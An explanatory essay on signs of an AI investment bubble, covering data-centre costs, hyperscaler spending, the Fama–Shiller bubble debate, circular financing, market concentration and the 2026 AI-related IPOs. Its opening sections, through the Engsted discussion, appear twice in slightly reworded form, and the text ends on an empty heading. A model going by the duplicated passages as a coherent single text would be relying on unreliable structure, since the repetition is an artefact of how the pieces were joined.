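# Signs of an AI investment bubble, and what its assets would be worth after a bust

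## What a bubble is, and who spends what in the AI boom

An investment bubble is a boom in which people pay more for an asset, or build more of it, than the income from it can justify. People often talk of bubbles when a new technology arrives, because nobody yet knows how much money it will make. Since the AI company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, technology firms, lenders and rich investors have put more than a trillion dollars into artificial intelligence. The money has gone into companies that develop AI, into the specialised chips that run it, and into data centres, the large buildings that house, power and cool the chips. Economists disagree about whether this is a bubble. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it is about definitions, because "bubble" covers two different problems and "AI" covers several industries that sell to one another.

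### Where a dollar goes

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, divides the industry into hardware makers, data centre owners that rent out computing capacity, and companies that develop AI models and sell access to them. An AI lab is a company that develops leading models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, along with Meta, which mostly uses its data centres for its own products. A neocloud is a newer company, such as CoreWeave, that rents out AI chips and usually buys them with borrowed money. These groups overlap. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing capacity and runs a lab.

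When a fund invests in an AI lab, some of the money goes on salaries, but a large part goes on computing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe three uses for that computing: research (running many small experiments with new methods), training (fitting a new model to data) and inference (running the finished model for customers). As of January 2026, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic rented their computing and owned no large data centres. Cloud companies commonly charge by the hour for each chip, and big customers negotiate contracts with a minimum yearly spend.

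The cloud company, though, had to buy the chips before it could rent them out, so it spent its own money first. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) calculates a cost of $8.2 billion for a typical campus drawing 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 American households use. That is $5.6 billion (about 68%) for computing equipment, $2.2 billion (about 27%) for the building and $0.4 billion (about 5%) for power lines and substations. The equipment includes whole racks of servers with their networking and storage, so chips alone account for a smaller share.

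Most of the equipment money goes to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and to related firms. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, Samsung and Micron supply memory, and companies such as Dell assemble the servers. Much of the American spending therefore goes to imports. The Harvard economist Furman (2026) assumes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that imports make up 75% of the extra spending, and closer to 90% for computers.

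A hyperscaler may lease a data centre for years from a developer that built it with money from property funds and lenders. Lenders like this arrangement because the tenant has a strong credit rating. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating in March 2026, and Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in an earlier draft that they were in effect renting the hyperscalers' creditworthiness along with their chips. Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that $26 billion of the $29 billion for Meta's 2025 data-centre expansion came from debt.

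Money also comes from customers. A company may pay a lab for each million tokens its software uses (a token is roughly a word), and an employer may pay a monthly subscription for its office workers. In the long run, these payments have to cover the whole chain of costs, from the lab's rent to the cloud provider's chips and the developer's loan. For now, investors and lenders cover a large shortfall.

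Some investors in AI companies are also their suppliers. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, while OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's cloud. Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from Amazon. In this arrangement, called circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppliers in other industries do this too, and it is not improper in itself, but the resulting sales are weaker evidence that anyone outside the circle wants the product.

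### The totals, and what they count

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Accountants spread the cost over the years they expect the asset to last, rather than subtracting it all from profit in the year the company pays. The amount they subtract each year is called depreciation.

In the third quarter of 2026, Google invested $51.4 billion, nearly all of it in technical infrastructure. About 65% of the infrastructure money went on servers and networking, which Google expects to last six years, and 35% on data centres, which have lives of seven to 40 years. (Van Nieuwerburgh's campus has almost the same proportions.) Spread over six years, the roughly $33 billion spent on equipment adds only about $1.4 billion a quarter to depreciation, so profits look much healthier than cash flow during a building boom. The depreciation charges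 continue after the building stops, and they will have been too small if the equipment wears out or becomes outdated in less than six years.

Published totals for the boom vary, mostly because they cover different companies. Van Nieuwerburgh counts the five hyperscalers named above, which spent about $97 billion in 2020. The research firm TrendForce adds four Chinese companies, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, in a forecast reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) leaves out Oracle and uses the spending forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give shareholders. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model meant to isolate AI spending.

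| Who counted | What they counted | 2025 | 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh | Five US hyperscalers | over $400bn | over $800bn | n/a |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | Nine US and Chinese cloud companies | about $465bn | $957bn | over $1.5tn in 2027 |
| Fitzgerald | Four US hyperscalers | n/a | $720–740bn | about $1tn in 2027 |
| Goldman Sachs, in Wang and Chen | AI-related spending only | n/a | $765bn | $1.6tn in 2031 |

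Spending about doubled between 2025 and 2026 on each of these counts that covers both years. None of the company totals measures AI spending exactly. Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter included warehouses and delivery, and its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion. The totals also leave out the neoclouds and some of what developers build for hyperscalers to lease. Forecasts have risen quickly, with TrendForce raising its expected growth for 2027 from 50% to 60% by October. Microsoft made the one small cut, lowering its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

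Furman puts the buildout in the United States alone at about 2½% of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. That figure covers all data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them, including those used for ordinary computing. The part above the 2015–2022 trend is 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that came from abroad, and imports do not count towards GDP, so Furman's simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model gives a boost to GDP of only 0.3%.

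Van Nieuwerburgh expects far more AI investment, totalling $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, or an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. The March draft of the paper gave comparable averages for earlier American booms of about 2.4% for railways (1865–1890), 1.6% for highways and 0.8% for telecom and fibre (1996–2003). But the railway figure measures money actually spent, whereas the AI figure is better read as what the industry intends to spend. It adds up projects that developers have announced or planned, many of which depend on the boom continuing, and it grew from $8.2 trillion to $10.3 trillion between the March and September drafts.

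### Price, value and the bubble part

Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics and is the best-known academic student of bubbles, thought that some of the fighting over them came from having no agreed definition. Shiller (2014) put the emotions of investors and the spread of stories at the centre. Finance theorists have a narrower definition, which Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, sets out as

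P = F + B.

A price bubble is a rise in asset prices beyond what the expected future income can justify. An asset's market price is P. Its fundamental value, F, is what its expected future income is worth today, with each future dollar marked down because it arrives late and may not arrive at all. The bubble part, B, is P minus F.

A share's price, P, can be looked up, but its fundamental value, F, has to be estimated because it depends on future income. Suppose a share trades at $200 and will pay its owner $5 next year. If that income grows at a steady rate g forever, and investors want a return of r for this level of risk, then F = 5 / (r − g).

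| Expected growth (g) | Required return (r) | F | Price minus F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | $125 | $75 |
| 5% | 8% | $167 | $33 |
| 5.5% | 8% | $200 | $0 |
| 6% | 8% | $250 | −$50 |
| 4% | 6.5% | $200 | $0 |

An analyst who expects 4% growth sees a large bubble in the share price, while one who expects 6% sees a bargain. The last row shows an analyst who also expects 4% growth but thinks the income is safer, and so finds no bubble. No fact available today can settle the disagreement, because in the 5.5% case about four-fifths of the $200 comes from income more than ten years away. The problem is worse for AI companies, since many of them have little or no profit now to grow from.

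This is the root of the objection that Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 prize with Shiller, has pressed for decades. Testing whether a price is right requires a model of what the right price would have been. "You need a model that tells you how prices get formed," Fama told the interviewer Walker in *Eugene Fama*. If the test fails, either the market got the price wrong or the model is wrong, and the test result doesn't show which. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem.

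Fama's Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), defines a bubble as an irrational price rise that implies a predictable fall, and finds "no reliable evidence that price declines are ever predictable". Some people do predict falls correctly. In January 2000, shortly before American shares crashed, Shiller warned that they were likely to lose money over the next ten years. Fama said of such forecasts, in a 2010 interview quoted by Econlib, that we celebrate the people who turn out right about high prices and forget the ones who turn out wrong.

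Engsted thinks the empirical argument misses an important kind of bubble. Investors can know that a price is too high and still hold the asset, provided they expect to sell it for more. The bubble part of the price must then grow, on average, at the return they require. If they require 8%, a bubble part of $50 must have an expected value of $54 next year. With a one-in-ten chance each year of falling to zero, it must reach $60 next year if it survives. Fama's evidence cannot rule out such a bubble, because the expected return is a normal 8% throughout and nobody can predict the crash.

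Such a bubble should be detectable, though, because its price rises further and further above dividends. Engsted tested for this by estimating how each month's ratio of American share prices to dividends depended on the previous month's, from 1881 to April 2000. A coefficient above 1 means the ratio grows explosively, and the estimate was 1.008, with a standard error of 0.003. That is decent evidence of a bubble in the whole market in the 1990s. The test needs less of a model than most do, because the dividends of an entire economy are unlikely to grow explosively.

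It is of limited help with AI. Engsted concedes that explosive growth in real earnings cannot be ruled out for individual companies, and that some technology firms of the 1990s may have had it. Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. With sales like that, its share price would be steep with or without a bubble.

Anyone who says AI shares are overpriced is also forecasting AI income and ought to state that forecast. The same applies to anyone who says there is no bubble. I don't think Fama's objection makes the question meaningless, but I think it shows that the debate should be about the forecast.

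## What a bubble is, and who spends what in the AI boom

An investment bubble is a boom in which people pay more for an asset, or build more of it, than the income from it can justify. The word often comes up when a new technology arrives, because nobody yet knows how much money it will make. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, technology firms, lenders and rich investors have put more than a trillion dollars into the companies that develop AI, the specialised chips that run it, and the data centres that house, power and cool the chips. Economists disagree about whether this is a bubble. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it is about terms, since "bubble" covers two different problems and "AI" covers several industries that sell to one another.

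### Where a dollar goes

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, sorts the industry into hardware makers, data centre owners that rent out computing capacity, and companies that develop AI models and sell access to them. An AI lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that develops leading models. The hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, plus Meta, which mostly uses its data centres for its own products. A neocloud is a newer company, such as CoreWeave, that rents out AI chips and usually buys them with borrowed money. These groups overlap. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out data centres and runs a lab.

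If a fund invests one dollar in an AI lab, some of it goes on salaries, but a large part goes on computing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that labs use computing for research (many small experiments with new methods), training (fitting a new model to data) and inference (running the finished model for customers). As of January 2026, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owned large data centres, so they rented computing. Cloud companies commonly charge by the hour for each chip, and big customers negotiate contracts with a minimum yearly spend.

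The cloud company, though, had to buy the chips before it could rent them out. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, calculates the cost of a typical campus drawing 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 American households use. The total is $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment (about 68%), $2.2 billion for the building (27%) and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure (5%). The equipment includes whole racks of servers with their networking and storage, so chips alone account for a smaller share.

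Much of the equipment money goes to Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and to related firms. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips, Samsung and Micron supply memory, and companies such as Dell assemble the servers. A lot of the spending in the American boom therefore goes to imports. The Harvard economist Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, assumes that imports make up 75% of the extra spending, and closer to 90% for computers.

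A hyperscaler may lease a data centre for years from a developer, who builds it with money from property funds and lenders. Lenders like these leases because the tenant has a strong credit rating. In March 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had no public rating, and as Van Nieuwerburgh put it in an earlier draft, they were in effect renting the hyperscalers' creditworthiness. Borrowing can cover most of a project's cost. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports $26 billion of debt for a $29 billion data-centre expansion that Meta negotiated in 2025.

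Money also comes from customers at the other end of the chain. A company may pay a lab for each million tokens its software uses (a token is roughly a word), and an employer may pay a monthly subscription for each worker. In the long run, these payments have to cover the costs of the whole chain, including the lab's rent, the cloud company's chips and the developer's loan. For now, investors and lenders cover a large shortfall.

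Some investors in AI companies are also their suppliers. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, while OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's cloud. Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic, which rents computing power from Amazon. In this arrangement, called circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. Circular financing isn't improper in itself, but it makes sales weaker evidence of demand from anyone other than the companies involved.

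### The totals, and what they count

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Accountants spread this cost over the years they expect an asset to last, rather than subtracting it all from profit in the year the company pays. The amount they subtract each year is called depreciation.

Google, for example, spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the vast majority of it on technical infrastructure. About 65% of the infrastructure spending went on servers and networking, which Google expects to last six years, and 35% on data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. (The split is almost the same for Van Nieuwerburgh's campus.) Google therefore spent roughly $33 billion on equipment in three months, but over a six-year life that adds only about $1.4 billion a quarter to depreciation. This makes profits look much healthier than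 cash flow during a building boom. The depreciation charges continue after the building stops, and if the equipment stops being worth using before the six years are up, the earlier charges will have been too small.

Published spending totals for the boom vary a good deal, mostly because they cover different companies. Van Nieuwerburgh counts the five American hyperscalers, which spent about $97 billion in 2020. The research firm TrendForce, cited in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, adds the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) leaves out Oracle and uses the spending forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give their shareholders. Goldman Sachs, cited in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), tries to isolate AI spending with a model.

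| Who counted | What they counted | 2025 | 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh | Five US hyperscalers | over $400bn | over $800bn | n/a |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | Nine US and Chinese cloud companies | about $465bn | $957bn | over $1.5tn in 2027 |
| Fitzgerald | Four US hyperscalers | n/a | $720–740bn | about $1tn in 2027 |
| Goldman Sachs, in Wang and Chen | AI-related spending only | n/a | $765bn | $1.6tn in 2031 |

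Spending about doubled between 2025 and 2026 in the counts that cover both years. None of the company totals measures AI spending exactly. Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 covered the whole company, including $51.1 billion for its cloud business. The totals also leave out the neoclouds and some of what developers build for hyperscalers to lease. Forecasts have risen quickly, with TrendForce raising its forecast for 2027 growth from 50% to 60% by October. The only move in the other direction was small. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

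Furman estimates that the buildout in the United States alone amounts to about 2½% of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. That figure covers all data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them, including those used for ordinary computing. Spending above the 2015–2022 trend is 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that went on imports, which do not count towards GDP, so Furman estimates, using a simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model, that the buildout raises GDP by only 0.3%.

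Van Nieuwerburgh expects AI investment to total $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. The March draft gives comparable averages for earlier American booms of about 2.4% for railways (1865–1890), 1.6% for highways and 0.8% for the telecom and fibre expansion of 1996–2003. The railway figure measures money that was spent, but the AI figure is better read as what the industry intends to spend, because it depends on a pipeline of projects, many of which will go ahead only if the boom continues. It also grew from $8.2 trillion in the March draft to $10.3 trillion in the September draft.

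### Price, value and the bubble part

Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics and is probably the best-known academic student of bubbles, suspected that some of the fighting over them came from having no agreed definition. Shiller (2014) put the emotions of investors and the spread of stories at the centre. Finance theorists have a narrower definition, which Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, sets out as

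P = F + B.

A price bubble is a rise in asset prices beyond what the expected future income can justify. The market price, P, is the sum of the fundamental value, F, and the bubble component, B. F is what the asset's expected future income is worth today, discounted for the delay and for the risk that it never arrives.

Anyone can look up a share's price, P, but its fundamental value, F, has to be estimated because it depends on future income. Suppose a share trades at $200 and will pay its owner $5 next year. If that income grows at a steady rate g for ever, and investors want a return of r for this level of risk, then F = 5 / (r − g).

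| Expected growth (g) | Required return (r) | F | Price minus F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | $125 | $75 |
| 5% | 8% | $167 | $33 |
| 5.5% | 8% | $200 | $0 |
| 6% | 8% | $250 | −$50 |
| 4% | 6.5% | $200 | $0 |

An analyst who expects 4% growth sees a large bubble in the share price, while one who expects 6% sees a bargain. The bottom row shows that an analyst who expects 4% growth but thinks the income is safer also finds no bubble. Facts available today can't settle the disagreement, because in the 5.5% case about four-fifths of the $200 comes from income more than ten years away. Many AI companies are even harder to value because they have little or no current profit from which to project growth.

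This is the basis of an objection that Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 prize with Shiller, has made since 1970. To test whether a price is right, an economist must first work out what the right price was. "You need a model that tells you how prices get formed," Fama told the interviewer Walker in *Eugene Fama*. If the test fails, either the price or the model is wrong, and the test can't show which. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem.

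In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (2013), Fama used "bubble" to mean an irrational rise in prices that implies a predictable fall, and found "no reliable evidence that price declines are ever predictable". People do sometimes predict declines correctly. In January 2000, shortly before American shares crashed, Shiller concluded that they would probably lose money over the next ten years. Fama addressed such cases in a 2010 interview quoted by Econlib, arguing that we celebrate the people who turn out right about high prices and forget the ones who turn out wrong.

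Engsted thinks the empirical argument misses an important kind of bubble. Investors can know that a price is too high and still hold the asset, provided they expect to sell it for more. For that to be worthwhile, the bubble part has to grow, on average, at the return they require. If r is 8%, a bubble part of $50 must have an expected value of $54 next year. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it bursts and goes to zero, it must reach $60 if it survives. The expected return is a normal 8% throughout. The bubble exists even though nobody can predict the crash, so Fama's evidence cannot rule it out.

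Such a bubble should be detectable, though, because the price rises further and further above dividends. Engsted tested for this by estimating how the ratio of American share prices to dividends in each month from 1881 to April 2000 depended on the previous month's ratio. A coefficient above 1 means explosive growth, and the estimate was 1.008, with a standard error of 0.003. That is decent evidence of a bubble in the whole market in the 1990s. The test depends less on a valuation model than most do, because the dividends of an entire economy are unlikely to grow explosively.

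Explosive price growth is a limited guide to whether AI stocks are in a bubble. Engsted concedes that a single company's real earnings can grow explosively, and that those of some technology firms in the 1990s may have done so. Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. With sales like that, its share price could climb steeply even without a bubble.

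So anyone who says that AI shares are overpriced, or that there is no bubble, is also forecasting AI income and ought to state that forecast. The objection moves the argument to the forecast, where it probably belongs, but does not make the question meaningless.

### Too expensive, or too much

Overbuilding means building more productive capacity than customers will pay for at a price that covers its cost. A company can overbuild even if its shares are never traded. Overbuilding and price bubbles often occur together because a high share price lets a company raise money cheaply, and companies use that money to build.

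O'Trakoun, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, describes in *Seeing Double* (2025) how share prices, investment and employment in American telecoms rose together in the late 1990s, after a 1996 law opened local telephone service to competition and fibre optics improved quickly. All three then fell together. The industry had far more capacity than it could sell, although demand eventually caught up.

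Tulips are the usual example of high prices without much building. Dutch buyers bid rare bulbs up to extraordinary sums in the winter of 1636–37, and prices collapsed in February, leaving little idle capacity behind. Economists still argue about how irrational the buyers were, which is the same problem Fama raised. Many of the internet companies of 1999 were closer to tulips than to telecoms, with large valuations and not much equipment.

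A clear case of overbuilding without high prices is harder to find. The nearest is the American railway boom before 1873. According to EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025), railway companies borrowed heavily to lay new lines until there were more railway bonds for sale than investors wanted. Many railways went bankrupt, a large New York bank failed with them, and a financial panic followed. Debt funded this overbuilding, as soaring shares did in 1999. The example is imperfect, since people who lend to a railway that cannot repay have also paid too much for its bonds. But more and more of the money for AI comes from lenders, so calm share prices would not prove that nobody is overbuilding.

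A fall in prices does not prove there was a bubble. If investors in the $200 share from the earlier example learn something that cuts their growth forecast from 5.5% to 4%, F drops to $125, the price follows, and the owners lose more than a third of their money even though the price never included a bubble. Something like this happened in March 2020, when shares fell by about a third within weeks because a pandemic had started. The drop in AI shares in autumn 2026 could likewise reflect a fall in F, or it could be a bubble deflating.

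A bubble that depends on resale is more likely in the shares of AI companies than in their chips. Engsted lists several restrictions on self-fulfilling bubbles, one of which is that they cannot exist in an asset with a fixed value on a known final date. If everyone knows the bubble part of the price will be zero at the end, nobody will pay for it the year before, or in any earlier year. An AI chip is roughly such an asset, because it will be scrap within some years, while a share in the company that owns the chip has no end date. Companies can still buy too many chips and pay too much for them, but that is a separate problem from a resale bubble.

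### One question for each layer

Wang and Chen argue that the question of whether AI is a bubble needs a separate answer for each layer of the industry. Chip makers have large sales and high margins today, partly because there are so few of them. The hyperscalers have strong older businesses to fall back on. Data-centre developers depend on getting electricity and on their equipment staying useful long enough to pay for itself. Labs are growing quickly, but their private valuations rest on generous assumptions about future margins, and some of their funding is circular. Companies selling applications built on other people's models often have thin profits and little to stop rivals copying them. As of May 2026, Wang and Chen concluded that AI was a real technological revolution with bubble-like pricing in some segments.

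Sorting by layer is sensible, but it can make the chip makers look safer than they are, because their sales are the hyperscalers' capital spending. If a cloud company with a million chips expands by 50% in a year, it orders 500,000 more. If its customers' demand then grows by a sixth the next year, it needs only 250,000 more on top of its 1.5 million. Leaving replacements aside, the chip maker's orders have halved while use of AI is still rising fast. Chip revenue is therefore good evidence of what cloud companies expect, but only indirect evidence of what the final customers will pay.

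The fact that AI works doesn't rule out a bubble. EconoFact describes how railways and the internet both brought large long-run returns after busts that ruined many of the companies that built them. One outcome it sketches for AI is a profitability bust, in which the gains are real but investors fail to collect them. Suppose an AI assistant saves an office $1,000 a month. If several labs sell nearly identical assistants, competition may push the price down to $30, leaving the office with the other $970. Only the $30, less the cost of the computing, counts towards F for the labs and the cloud companies behind them.

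## Capital concentrated in a few firms and fortunes

Most of the money in the AI boom passes through a few companies and investors. A few companies make up an outsized share of the American stock market, a few private firms take most of the world's venture capital, and a few founders, governments and holding companies supply much of the cash. These kinds of concentration mean different things, though commentators tend to treat them as one sign of a bubble. A company can dominate the stock market because it earns a lot, whereas the concentration of private wealth mainly affects how long the spending can last.

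### Half of an index

The S&P 500 tracks about 500 large American companies, weighted by market value. Carlson's *It's a Concentrated World* (2026) puts the ten largest at almost 40% of the index in September 2026, up from 17% in 2015. Not all ten are AI companies. Apple, which was the largest in November at $5.1 trillion, ahead of Microsoft and Nvidia (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), spends little on data centres compared with the hyperscalers.

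*The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) counts 41 AI-related companies in the index: 29 that work directly on AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. In October they made up 48.7% of the index. Bianco compared this share with a Bank of America chart of past booms, and only the nineteenth-century railway boom was higher. The comparison probably exaggerates how large the AI boom is relative to earlier ones, because Bianco replaced the bank's AI group with this broader one but didn't broaden the groups for the earlier booms. The figure for 2000 would also be higher if it included every utility and equipment maker with a stake in the internet.

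A company's share of the market's value means little without its share of profits, since a company that earns a third of all profits should make up roughly a third of the market. J.P. Morgan Asset Management estimated in late 2025 that the ten largest companies made up about 40% of the index's value and earned about a third of its profits. On those figures, investors paid roughly a third more for a dollar of the top ten's profit than for a dollar of the other companies'. In March 2000, technology companies made up about a third of the index's value and earned about a sixth of its profits, so a dollar of their profit cost about two and a half times as much as a dollar of other companies' profit.

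A much more dramatic figure in circulation is that about 80% of the S&P 500's estimated 2027 earnings depend on ten companies (Tapper 2026, *AI concentration*, a pensions blog). That can't be right as a share of total earnings. If companies with 40% of the index's value earned 80% of its profit, a dollar of their profit would cost a sixth as much as a dollar of anyone else's, which is implausibly low. The figure makes more sense as a share of the *growth* in earnings that analysts expect. That would still be worrying, because the market's forecast growth would depend mostly on ten companies.

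### Pledged money and paid money

Venture capital is money that funds invest in private companies in return for shares. The data firm Crunchbase counted about $300 billion in venture investment worldwide in the first quarter of 2026 and classed about 80% as AI. Nearly two-thirds of the total went to four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's lab xAI, and Google's driverless-car affiliate Waymo. OpenAI's $122 billion round, the largest ever, inflated that share. But Anthropic (2026) raised another $65 billion in May, at a valuation of $965 billion.

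Companies usually announce the largest figure that a deal could reach, and some of the money arrives late or never.

| Backer and recipient | Announced | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, in OpenAI | up to $100bn (September 2025) | A $30bn share purchase took its place in February 2026 |
| Amazon, in OpenAI | $50bn (February 2026) | $15bn at the start, $35bn only if OpenAI meets certain conditions |
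| SoftBank, in OpenAI | $30bn (February 2026), after about $35bn already paid | Three instalments of $10bn, due in April, July and October 2026 |
| Seven chip and cloud companies, in Anthropic | $26bn (November 2026) | Paid in full when the listing closed |

The four headline figures add up to $206 billion. Without Amazon's conditional part and the $70 billion that Nvidia never firmly promised, they come to $101 billion. The gap is even wider for Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced in January 2025. The partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, but they still had to find much of the money.

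Private prices also deserve more suspicion than public ones. In 1977 the economist Edward Miller pointed out that if investors disagree about a share and the sceptics cannot bet against it, the optimists set the price. Sceptics can bet against Nvidia by borrowing its shares and selling them, but they cannot easily do that with a private lab. When a lab sells $65 billion of shares at a valuation of $965 billion, the buyers of less than 7% of the company set the price of the rest.

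### Founders, governments and SoftBank

Elon Musk owned roughly two-fifths of SpaceX going into its listing, a stake that would be worth nearly $800 billion at the company's November value of about $1.95 trillion. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, which made it an AI company as well as a rocket and satellite business. Larry Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle. Mark Zuckerberg owns only about an eighth of Meta, but his shares carry extra votes. They give him around 60% of the total, so he can outvote all other shareholders on how much Meta spends. Family offices, the private firms that manage one family's money, have also bought into the labs, though they seldom disclose how much.

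Governments invest through sovereign wealth funds, which manage a state's savings. MGX holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the Qatar Investment Authority has stakes in Anthropic and xAI, and Singapore's GIC has one in Anthropic. Holding stakes in several rival labs protects a fund against backing the wrong one, but doesn't help if investors have overpaid for all of them.

SoftBank, the Japanese holding company that Masayoshi Son runs, is the most exposed of the large backers. Counting the 2026 instalments, it is investing roughly $65 billion in OpenAI for about 13% of the company. To pay for it, SoftBank sold its whole Nvidia stake in 2025 and arranged a $40 billion loan in March 2026.

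### How the 2026 listings reached savers

Until the summer of 2026, ordinary savers could own the leading American labs only indirectly, for example through Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. In June, SpaceX raised about $75 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in July, and Anthropic raised more than SpaceX in November. The three IPOs were the largest ever and took place within six months, and all three companies have a large stake in AI. The whole American IPO market raised $45 billion in 2025, according to Aristotle Capital's *2026 mega ipo wave*.

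News outlets reported that Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, but the banks then used an option to buy more shares, which took the total to $93.5 billion. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC also bought $26 billion of shares privately at the same $83 price. All seven either rent computing power to AI labs or make parts for the machines that provide it. About 22% of the combined $119.5 billion therefore came from Anthropic's direct or indirect suppliers, which is a clear case of circular financing.

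The public bought only about 6% of Anthropic. The rest stayed with founders, employees and earlier investors, who usually agree not to sell for some months (a lock-up). Index funds buy the shares in an index in proportion to their weights, without judging whether the prices are fair. Most big indexes count only a company's free float, the shares that outsiders can trade, so a newly listed company's weight starts small and grows as lock-ups expire. Aristotle Capital estimates that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI would together make up 0.5–1.8% of the S&P 500 if they joined on listing, and 4.5–7% after one to two years.

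Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion and belongs to an index whose members are worth $60 trillion. If 6% of its shares can be publicly traded (its float), it counts as $90 billion in the index, and a saver with $100,000 in an index fund owns about $150 of it. If the float rises to 60%, the company counts as $900 billion and the saver owns about $1,500, even though the saver made no decision and the share price didn't change. If index funds hold a fifth of every company in the index, they must buy about $160 billion of the newly tradable shares from early investors, paying with new savings or by selling a little of everything else.

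How soon this happens depends on rules that index providers rewrote during the year. Nasdaq cut the waiting period for the Nasdaq 100 to 15 days, and FTSE Russell cut its own to five for the largest listings. SpaceX joined the Russell 1000 about a week after its debut. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) said Anthropic would likely join the Russell 1000 on 11 December and the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December. The bank Berenberg thought index funds might buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in the first month, while the research firm Intropic estimated their purchases at 29% of the shares on offer.

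The S&P 500's provider considered halving its twelve-month wait for very large companies but decided against it in June (FitzGerald, 2026, *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion*). A new member must also show a profit, and Anthropic lost about $81 billion in the first half of 2026. (Fortune reported that most of the next quarter's $23.3 billion loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, so these losses are a poor guide to how much cash the company is spending.) Anthropic therefore can't join before late 2027. Savers in S&P 500 funds still own some of Anthropic indirectly, because Amazon and Google each hold more than 5% of it. If Anthropic's value falls, Amazon's and Google's will fall a little too.

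*Financial stability risks from large IPOs, equity issuance and passive investing* (Scommegna, 2026), a special feature in the November review of the European Central Bank (ECB), assesses what large listings mean for financial stability. An earlier ECB article (Siciliano, 2024) warned that passive investing, which means copying an index as index funds do, may make shares move more closely together and may increase concentration, leaving savers more exposed to trouble at individual large companies. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports the bank's concern that a wave of large IPOs could be a sign of exuberance late in a boom. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes AI financing as opaque because companies own stakes in one another and promise to buy one another's products.

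*ECB warns AI share boom could end in 'abrupt repricing'* (Euronews, 2026) reports that euro area funds have bought heavily into AI, so European savers could lose a lot if AI shares fall. Tapper quotes a Financial Times report that three-quarters of the world's largest pension plans have already moved as much as 10% of their assets out of the United States, partly for fear of an AI bubble.

For now, though, the new listings are a small part of what savers own. In June 2026, Vanguard's S&P 500 fund held $1.675 trillion, 38% of it in information technology, and did not yet own any shares of SpaceX or Anthropic. The listings matter more because they let venture funds, employees and rich individuals sell their shares, month by month, to people saving for retirement, who then take on the risk that the labs are overpriced.

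### Railways and dot-coms

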